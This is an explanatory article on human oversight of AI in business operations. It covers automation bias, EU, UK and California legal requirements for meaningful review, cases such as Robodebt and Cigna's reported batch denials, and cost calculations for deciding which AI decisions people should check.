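# Human oversight of AI in business operations: controls, automation bias and the effect of staff cuts

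## What human oversight of AI at work means

Human oversight of AI is the arrangements by which people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system in use. In business operations, such a system may rank job applicants, answer customers, release payments, change software or recommend whether an insurer should pay a claim, and the company relies on people to catch its errors. People exercise this oversight in quite different ways. A claims handler may sign off each payment, an auditor may read a batch of closed files every month, and a manager may rule that the software must never refuse a claim on its own.

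*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The organisation has to assign the role, train whoever fills it and give that person a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake does not count. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The least demanding way to reduce harm is a handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the reviewer has to recognise a wrong output and decide whether to override it. The hardest is what they call synergy, in which the person and AI together do better than either would separately. This requires the reviewer to correct wrong outputs without adding errors by changing correct ones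 (false overrides).

### Where the person stands

Practitioners usually describe a human overseer's role by its position relative to a loop. In the version in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. But people use these terms loosely. "Human in the loop" can mean an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly prompts for labels, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

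Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose classifying a person's role by what happens if they do nothing. The person is a gate if there is no output, and a switch if the process continues anyway and they could only have diverted it. They illustrate this with two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation: in the first, the computer acts if a human approves, and in the next, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. The two look almost the same on paper, but when the reviewer is off sick, every case waits under the approval rule and goes through under the veto rule.

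At work a person can stand in five places.

| Position | If the person does nothing | What a correction can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding with AI advice | No decision | The decision at hand |
| Approval gate | The output waits | The output at hand |
| Watching and intervening | The output takes effect | The output at hand, if the person is quick enough |
| Sampling review | The output has already taken effect | Later outputs, and the reviewed case if the company can reopen it |
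| Setting limits in advance | The system runs within the last limits set | All later outputs of the kind that the limits cover |

Baum and Laux's test gives the same result for deciding with AI advice and for working an approval gate, but the person's task differs. A person who receives advice still has to form the decision, like the judge in one of their examples who weighs a reoffending score alongside the law and the facts of the case. At an approval gate, the person accepts or rejects a complete decision. *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, by the insurer Allianz, describes a gate the company uses for claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in severe weather. Software agents check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due. An audit agent then summarises their decisions, and a person decides on the payment. Allianz says a claim reaches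 that human review less than five minutes after the customer files it.

Watching and intervening suits processes that run continuously. Baum and Laux describe an operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and camera feeds and steps in when something looks wrong. This works only if the operator has enough time to intervene. A car's emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to veto, and a payment that leaves the bank within a second is similarly hard to stop.

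Sampling review means checking a share of decisions after they have taken effect. Its corrections mostly benefit later cases, through new settings or retraining, although an insurer can often reopen a claim that it underpaid. If a company holds back a day's decisions until someone has checked them, Baum and Laux class the review with live monitoring despite the delay, because it comes before the decisions take effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors for three months as they did after-the-fact review, reading records of students' conversations with an AI system and giving structured feedback on its answers. According to the study, this kind of review is likely to spread as AI systems act more on their own, because the delay lets one person cover far more output. The delay also means that harm to an individual is discovered late.

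A company can also set limits in advance, such as a maximum payout or a list of claim types that the software may not handle. The person then judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, rather than whether each decision is acceptable. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement only if someone can look at the results and revise the limits; otherwise it is ordinary system design. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and cases in which the system is uncertain go to human experts. Such a referral rule protects only against errors in cases that the system flags as uncertain. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over unusual cases, since many have no mechanism for doing so.

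Most real processes combine these positions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering them by stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps by itself. Companies do sell agents that stop and ask for approval, so the same work overstates the case when it calls approving every agent action impossible by construction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users then tend to develop approval fatigue, approving one request after another until they no longer pay close attention to them.

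The person who works through cases with the AI is often also the only one who checks it. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this double role, because someone who keeps a process moving has little distance from it. Where a company cannot avoid the double role, they suggest a second, independent layer that reviews patterns across many cases or compliance with legal and organisational rules. They reserve the word "oversight" for people who stand outside the process and can correct it. Businesses use the term more broadly to include approval gates, and it has that broader meaning here. The reason for the narrower definition still matters for these gates, because a person who has to click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging it, meets the formal requirement but provides no oversight.

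### Being present and being able to change the outcome

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person overseeing meets all four of their conditions.

The first condition in Sterz and colleagues' account is causal power, which means the person must be able to affect the system or its consequences. Someone who can only watch a mistake happen lacks it, as does someone with what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or objections that nobody in the workplace acts on. Poland's public employment service came close to this between 2014 and 2019. According to the EDPS, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received, and client advisers had the formal authority to change the category. But the advisers had heavy workloads,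 little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. As a result, although advisers were involved in every case, those in some offices could change almost no categories.

Epistemic access means knowing well enough, though not necessarily perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. At a gate like the Australian one, where software writes the summary that the person reads, the reviewer's epistemic access depends largely on whether a mistaken finding about the customer's cover would show in that summary, and on whether the reviewer can easily open the original claim.

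Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this ability away, and so can the job itself. For example, oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles fails if the work is so uneventful that even a conscientious person's mind wanders. The EDPS, restating the conditions for practitioners, instead emphasizes agency, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. In practice, this also means being able to do so without fearing the employer's reaction.

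The last condition, fitting intentions, requires that the person wants to reduce the risk. People more often fail it because their roles conflict than out of ill will, which is rare. For example, a personnel manager may have to guard against unfair rankings while also being responsible for inviting only the best-looking candidates to interview.

On this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. Reviewers who lacked the power, information or self-control to stop an error are therefore not morally responsible for it, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility. Gaube and colleagues similarly point out that badly designed arrangements in companies create an illusion of control, because they make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

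Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that "sufficient" power and "fitting" intentions are vague, but say this is deliberate because overseeing a factory robot requires different things from overseeing an admissions tool. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough. The four conditions are therefore most useful for ruling arrangements out, since a review that fails one of them is unlikely to work. Only measurement can show whether a review that seems to meet all four still misses errors.

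### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other available evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may accept a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem that the system did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes both errors in settings such as aviation and task monitoring.

An older argument is about how automation changes the whole job, not just how a person treats a given output. Bainbridge (1983) made it in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about process plants with examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate partly because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks, and has to monitor the automatic system and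 take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge also declines, because people recall best what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator takes over, so the work requires more skill than usual, even though the operator's skill has declined. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

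Monitoring is no easier, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The company also installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet now asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the most successful systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

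Some of this applies less well to office work. A claim can usually wait ten minutes, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The half-hour limit also applies to watching for rare events, which differs from reading one file after another. The point about lost practice applies better. Once software settles the routine claims, handlers see mainly the disputed and unusual ones, and newcomers never work through enough ordinary claims to learn what one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, contending that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence of this deskilling among agent users as still emerging.

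### How oversight gets displaced

A business displaces human oversight of AI when it replaces human checks, lets them become a formality, or loses the staff able to make them. These three forms of displacement leave different evidence.

A company can replace human reviewers with software. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. These reviews ask questions such as whether a new feature on Instagram or WhatsApp could violate privacy or harm minors. Human evaluators had previously done almost all of this work. Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details to Fortune (2025), but said that it used technology for low-risk decisions and relied on human expertise for novel or complex issues. If Meta sorts cases soundly, the change resembles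 what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, which is to match the level of oversight to the stakes. Much therefore depends on who decides that a case is low-risk, and how. Replacing reviewers in this way is at least visible, since someone has to plan and approve it.

Reviewers can also keep approving a system's outputs without scrutinizing them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. Investigations found that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS treats the case as a failure of fitting intentions caused by management. It also cites the term "quasi-automation" for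 decisions that people make in name while relying on a system's recommendation. The records of such a process look sound because every case has an approval. A high rate of agreement does not prove that scrutiny has stopped, since a careful reviewer of a mostly correct system would also agree with it most of the time. A silent approval, one with no comment, change or other trace of examination, is therefore consistent with either careful review or none.

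In the third form, the people able to check the AI's work have left. The procedure may still name a reviewer, and that reviewer may be diligent, but nobody in the department has done the work unaided for long enough to recognise a plausible wrong answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe the end point as an organisation in which no one remaining understands the work well enough to oversee it. Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators points to the same outcome, reached through retirement and ordinary turnover without any dismissals. A company may not notice the loss until an unusual case arrives or the AI stops working.

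### An invented claims desk

The calculations in later sections use invented figures for a fictional claims desk at an insurer. An AI system reads each incoming claim and recommends how to handle it, and human reviewers can check the recommendation.

| Quantity | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Claims per month | 10,000 |
| Share of AI recommendations that are wrong | 4% |
| Loss from each error that nobody catches | $500 |
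| Time for one review | 6 minutes |
| Cost of one review | $4 |
| Reviewers | 9 |
| Review hours per reviewer per month | 120 |

Using the same figures for every claim is a simplification. In a real claims department, errors are more common in some types of claim than in others, and a mistake on a claim for a burnt-out house costs far more than one on a claim for a freezer of spoiled food.

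## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The EU, the UK and California do not require a company to involve a person in every decision its AI makes. The duty depends on what the system is for and how its decisions affect people. An insurer that uses software to refuse a customer's claim, for example, faces requirements that do not apply when it uses the same software to sort post. In the EU, these requirements come mainly from the AI Act, which regulates certain systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates certain decisions about individuals.

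### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. For office work, the relevant list is Annex III, which includes systems for screening job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, assessing a consumer's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The list does not include claims handling or releasing payments to suppliers.

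Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces Article 14, the provision on human oversight. The article places the first duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

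These rules do not require an approval gate. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so live monitoring or sampling could be enough for some uses. Article 14 prescribes a specific check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For those systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

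Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on. This is a modest requirement, since a reviewer can know about automation bias and still show it. The article has a stronger requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no detection rate or other measure of effectiveness.

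Article 26 covers the deployer, the company that uses the system. According to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and inform workers before using a high-risk system on them. DLA Piper points out that the deployer controls much of what makes oversight work, including how long reviewers have for each case and how the company measures their productivity. The provider must supply instructions that state the expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures. The deployer can use these instructions as a starting point for training reviewers.

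These duties do not apply yet. The regulation that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The high-risk rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I from 2 August 2028 (Council of the EU, 2026).

A system already on the market or in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender could therefore keep using an older scoring tool without meeting Articles 14 and 26, unless someone significantly redesigns it.

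### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to claims handling. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is a standard example, and refusing a claim for a burnt-out house would very likely qualify too. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* says a company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the individual makes it necessary, the law permits it, or the individual has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the individual can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Health data, which many claims contain, is subject to tighter limits.

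A person can therefore intervene before or after the decision. The Dutch data protection authority explains in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that a decision is no longer solely automated, and falls outside Article 22, if a person meaningfully intervenes beforehand. Otherwise the company needs one of the three grounds and, usually, someone to hear objections. An insurer could have a handler decide every refusal, or automate refusals where it has a ground and staff an appeals desk. The appeals desk needs fewer people, but it corrects only the errors that customers notice and have the energy to dispute.

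A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer. EU guidelines quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require more than "a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the applicant would lack legal protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain the score.

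The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the court did not say how much reliance is too much. But an insurer is in a similar position to that lender if its handlers refuse nearly every claim that a vendor's fraud model marks as suspicious. In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may, without specific legislation, use algorithms to select cases for closer inspection. Its conditions include checking beforehand for the risk of discrimination and having a person meaningfully assess each selected case.

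### A practical test of meaningful review

Neither law defines "meaningful" or "effective" review precisely enough to design a job around it. The most detailed guidance is in the EDPS's 2025 report, its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* of May 2026, and the Dutch authority's tool. Together, they can be summarized as five requirements.

| Requirement | Question for the company | Sign of failure |
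|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the reviewer change the outcome without fear of reprisal? | Rejecting the AI's output needs a manager's permission, but accepting it does not |
| Competence | Could the reviewer decide the case without the AI? | Nobody on the team has done so for a year |
| Information | Can the reviewer see the evidence, including facts that the AI did not use? | The screen shows only a score or a summary |
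| Time | Does the workload allow for reading difficult cases? | Targets follow the number of cases that arrive |
| Record | Can the company show what the reviewer examined and why they decided as they did? | The log holds only a name and a time |

This is a working test with no legal force. The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions and says it is not a formal compliance tool. The Dutch document is a consultation draft from March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates the final version to 23 July 2025 and summarises similar demands.

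To give reviewers authority, the EDPS recommends stating the power to override in their task description and granting them a formal right to halt the entire system when they suspect a systematic fault. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a manager who sees at once that an automated alert about an underperforming employee concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to change it. In another of its examples, an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The assessors can still change any single claim, but their employer has limited how often they may do so.

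A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the algorithm. The Dutch tool suggests asking whether reviewers know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and notes that evaluating its output can be harder than making the original decision. If one person cannot know both fields, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes a team that combines them. It also cites an Austrian court ruling that companies must train and instruct staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how reviewers decide without the system. Such a test would also show whether a department has lost the people who can do the work unaided.

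Reviewers often need information that is not in the data the system used. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field may be blank because the customer's address is protected. A person who could open the file would quickly spot either. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that if reviewers have no room to consider additional facts, the decision might still count as solely automated. Even with access to the file, reviewers may struggle to understand the system. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, respondents to the consultation described some algorithms as virtually impossible to follow.

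The Dutch authority holds that the right review time depends on the decision, and suggests estimating it by working through the process several times with reviewers. The EDPS would cap each reviewer's workload per shift and keep them free of other tasks while they review. Neither regulator sets a minimum time per case, but both approaches start from how long a proper review takes. Many companies instead divide the number of cases by the staff available, which can produce a target that no careful reviewer could meet.

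Records of human review matter because regulators may ask for proof. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, published a response listing its regulator's criticisms of its automated selection tools. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to demonstrate it. A company whose reviewers are diligent but leave no record of their work would face the same criticism.

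Recording overrides can also discourage reviewers from making them. In the Polish employment service, a handbook told advisers that the system logged every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check. Advisers rarely overrode the algorithm. DLA Piper describes a more ordinary case, in which disagreeing with the system takes more justification than agreeing and acceptance becomes routine. Asking for a brief reason in both cases would remove that difference, although it takes time and some reviewers will paste in stock phrases. Only testing reviewers on cases with known errors can establish whether their reasons reflect real scrutiny.

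### Cigna's batch denials

Reporting on the American health insurer Cigna shows that a qualified person can sign a decision without really making it. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a system called PxDx that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna considered acceptable for it. When the two did not match, a company doctor could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The journalists reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

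At that speed, one reviewer at the invented claims desk would finish the month's 10,000 claims in three hours and twenty minutes. At the desk's six minutes per review, the same claims would take 1,000 hours. If the reporting is accurate, Cigna's doctors had the competence and formal authority to decide differently but lacked the time and information.

Cigna disputed this account, saying that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that used no artificial intelligence and helped to pay doctors faster. Cigna may be right about the technology, but the doctors may still not have reviewed anything, because a doctor can sign off on a fixed rule's output without checking it as easily as on a learned model's.

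In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California, alleging that it had denied claims without the individual review by a doctor that their plans promised. In March 2025 the judge in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* dismissed part of the case and allowed part of it to proceed. That ruling did not establish how the doctors worked, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The 1.2-second figure comes from journalism, and the claim that no doctor really decided is still only an allegation by the plaintiffs.

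### The UK, California and Singapore

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Companies no longer need one of the three EU grounds to automate most significant decisions, but they must tell the people affected, let them make their case and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a British insurer may have more freedom to automate decisions on claims for stolen bicycles than on claims for back injuries.

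California's privacy regulations define the reviewer's task more precisely. They apply to significant decisions in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Signing off decisions in a batch would fail the second condition, even if the person signing was fully qualified. Without such involvement, a business must give people advance notice and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A separate law of September 2026 on firing by AI alone may also affect employers in the state.

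Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary. It recommends choosing checkpoints where an AI agent must wait for human approval, particularly before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. It also recommends auditing whether that oversight stays effective. A company following it would decide in advance which of a payment agent's actions need approval, such as changing a supplier's bank details, and which do not, such as looking up an invoice.

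### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, thinks such requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. In his view, the policies then legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of defending its decision to use the system. He proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before deployment.

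A European Commission study supports part of his argument. As the EDPS describes it, the researchers ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, so having a professional review the unfair system's recommendations did not make it safe to use.

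The regulators largely accept the point about defective systems. The EDPS rejects using human oversight to justify deploying a poor algorithm, and notes that companies may test less carefully when they expect people to catch errors. Under its checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its owner has dealt with the risks. The checklist also recommends measuring error detection and reporting the results to management. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, but he would make the evidence a condition of deployment. His proposal also relies on public approval, and a private insurer has no obvious equivalent.

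The other objection is that reviewers can be blamed unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can end up absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. A legal duty to name a reviewer can make this easier by identifying in advance someone to blame. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a similar warning from Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, that reviewers may take the blame for harm actually caused by poor design or the decision to deploy the algorithm.

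The EDPS says an organisation should respond to a failure by looking for its root cause. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise says responsibility for the algorithm should not lie with the reviewer alone, though it accepts that reviewers can face consequences for wrong decisions. If a handler at an insurer approves a wrong refusal, the inquiry would therefore also cover the manager who set the handler's daily target.

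## Deciding which AI decisions a person should check

Where the law leaves the choice open, a company has to decide which AI decisions a person should check. Checking every decision has drawbacks, because reviewers cost money, miss some errors and overturn some correct decisions. Salgado-Criado (2025) argues in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that every AI application needs oversight, regardless of its risk level. Whether a person, a machine or a combination should provide it depends on their relative speed, reliability, cost and precision. For example, a bank's anti-money-laundering team could automate the handling of low-priority alerts to spend more time on critical ones.

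The choice depends on four properties of the decision:

- how much harm an error would do, to the customer as well as the company
- whether the company could reverse the decision afterwards
- how often the AI is wrong on cases of this kind
- whether a person would make the outcome more accurate

A person's check may not improve an AI decision, though it is easy to assume that it will. Decisions are also often only partly reversible. An insurer can pay a customer the rest of an underpaid claim months later, but the customer may have borrowed money in the meantime.

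| Arrangement | Suits decisions where | Example at an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation with sampling review | Errors are rare or cheap, and the company can reopen the case | A small claim for spoiled food |
| Approval gate | Errors are expensive or hard to reverse, and reviewers catch enough of them | A large payment to a bank account that changed last week |
| Human decision with AI advice | The person has evidence that the AI lacks, and tests show that the advice helps | A disputed injury claim |
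| Human decision alone | The AI does poorly on such cases, or its advice makes people less accurate | The first claims under a new type of policy |

### The value of one review

A company can estimate whether reviewing a case is worth the cost by comparing the expected loss with and without review. If p is the AI's error rate and L is the loss from an uncaught error, the expected loss without review is p·L.

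With review, the company pays the review cost, c. A reviewer with detection rate d still misses a share 1 − d of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of p·(1 − d)·L. The reviewer also wrongly changes a share f of the AI's correct outputs. If each of these false overrides costs M, they add (1 − p)·f·M. Subtracting all three costs from p·L gives:

**Value of one review = p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·f·M**

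At the invented claims desk, p is 4%, L is $500 and c is $4. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct recommendations, and that each wrong change costs $200.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Amount per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided by catching errors | 0.04 × 0.60 × $500 | $12.00 |
| Cost of the review | | −$4.00 |
| Cost of false overrides | 0.96 × 0.02 × $200 | −$3.84 |
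| Value of one review | | $4.16 |

If the same reviewers caught only 14% of errors, they would avoid $2.80 of losses per claim, and the company would lose $5.04 on each review. Review breaks even if reviewers catch about 39% of errors. If they never changed a correct recommendation, catching 20% would be enough. A company that counts the errors its reviewers catch, but not the correct recommendations they change, can therefore badly overestimate the value of review.

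If reviewers detect 60% of errors, reviewing all 10,000 claims catches 240 of the month's 400 errors but turns 192 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. The error rate therefore falls only from 4% to 3.52%. The review still saves $41,600 a month because a false override costs less than half as much as an uncaught error. If both cost $500, reviewing would lose $1.60 per claim.

The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it, and that the correction prevents the whole loss. This is reasonable for an approval gate. In sampling review, L should include only the loss the company can still recover. If reopening a claim recovers $300 of the $500, the same review loses $0.64. An approval gate makes every customer wait, so the company should add the cost of that delay to c.

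The result is only as accurate as the estimates of d and f, which a company should measure on cases with known answers. Managers who guess may be far too optimistic about d because they overlook automation bias and approval fatigue.

### Routing by risk

An average error rate doesn't show whether the AI makes more errors on some claims than on others. Suppose the desk can rank its claims by risk, and the riskiest fifth contains 70% of the AI's errors. Under the formula, a person should then check the riskiest fifth but not the rest.

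| | Riskiest fifth | Other claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per month | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| AI errors | 280 | 120 | 400 |
| Error rate | 14% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Value of one review | $34.56 | −$3.44 | $4.16 |
| Value of reviewing the whole group | $69,120 | −$27,520 | $41,600 |

Checking only the riskiest fifth of claims would save the desk $27,520 more each month than checking all of them, and would take 200 review hours instead of 1,000. With these costs and this detection rate, review is worthwhile for any group of claims with an error rate above about 2.6%.

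The size of the loss matters as much as the error rate. If the AI is wrong on 1% of house-fire claims but each error costs $10,000, a review gains about $52, assuming the other figures stay the same. A company should therefore rank decisions by the error rate multiplied by the loss. To build the ranking, it could have people check a random sample of past decisions and see which features, such as the type of claim, missing documents or a recent change to the policy, go with errors.

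Routing also depends on the ranking being right. If the ranking were no better than chance, the fifth of decisions chosen for review would contain only a fifth of the errors. Reviewing them would save $8,320 a month, compared with $41,600 from reviewing everything.

### Do people improve on the AI's decisions?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

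People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second comparison matters more to a company that could automate the decision. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

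Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. When classifying bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer helps least where the AI outperforms people most, which is also where a company is most likely to automate.

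These were mostly experiments on older systems, and the results varied widely. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the findings apply more to AI advice than to sampling review or dividing cases between people and software. Neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence significantly changed performance.

Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion for hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied job tests at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations more often made worse hires on average. An earlier version of the paper covered 131 locations that adopted the test at different times, and found that testing increased the time new hires stayed by about 15%.

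The comparison was between managers, so it cannot show which individual overrides were good, and some may have been. How long someone stays in a job is also an incomplete measure of how well they work. The tests predate current AI, but the finding undermines the assumption that experienced managers overrule a score mainly because they know something the score leaves out.

Professional skill doesn't guarantee good use of AI advice either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but its predictions did not improve their average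 performance. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved it.

The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI's prediction when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both were based on the same X-ray. A claims handler who has looked at photographs of a damaged car could make the second mistake by counting the AI's reading of the same photographs as a second opinion.

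Agarwal and colleagues made a calculation like the one for the claims desk. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and asked who should look for airspace opacity, a sign of possible lung disease, as the cost of a missed case rose. If a missed case cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. At very high costs, people should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI dated from 2019, so these percentages do not apply to current systems, but the result shows why "human decision alone" should be an option even when an accurate AI is available.

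### Confidence thresholds and learned deferral

A confidence threshold is a simple way to decide which cases a person should check. The AI gives each case a probability. The company automates the decision when the probability is high or low enough, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a person.

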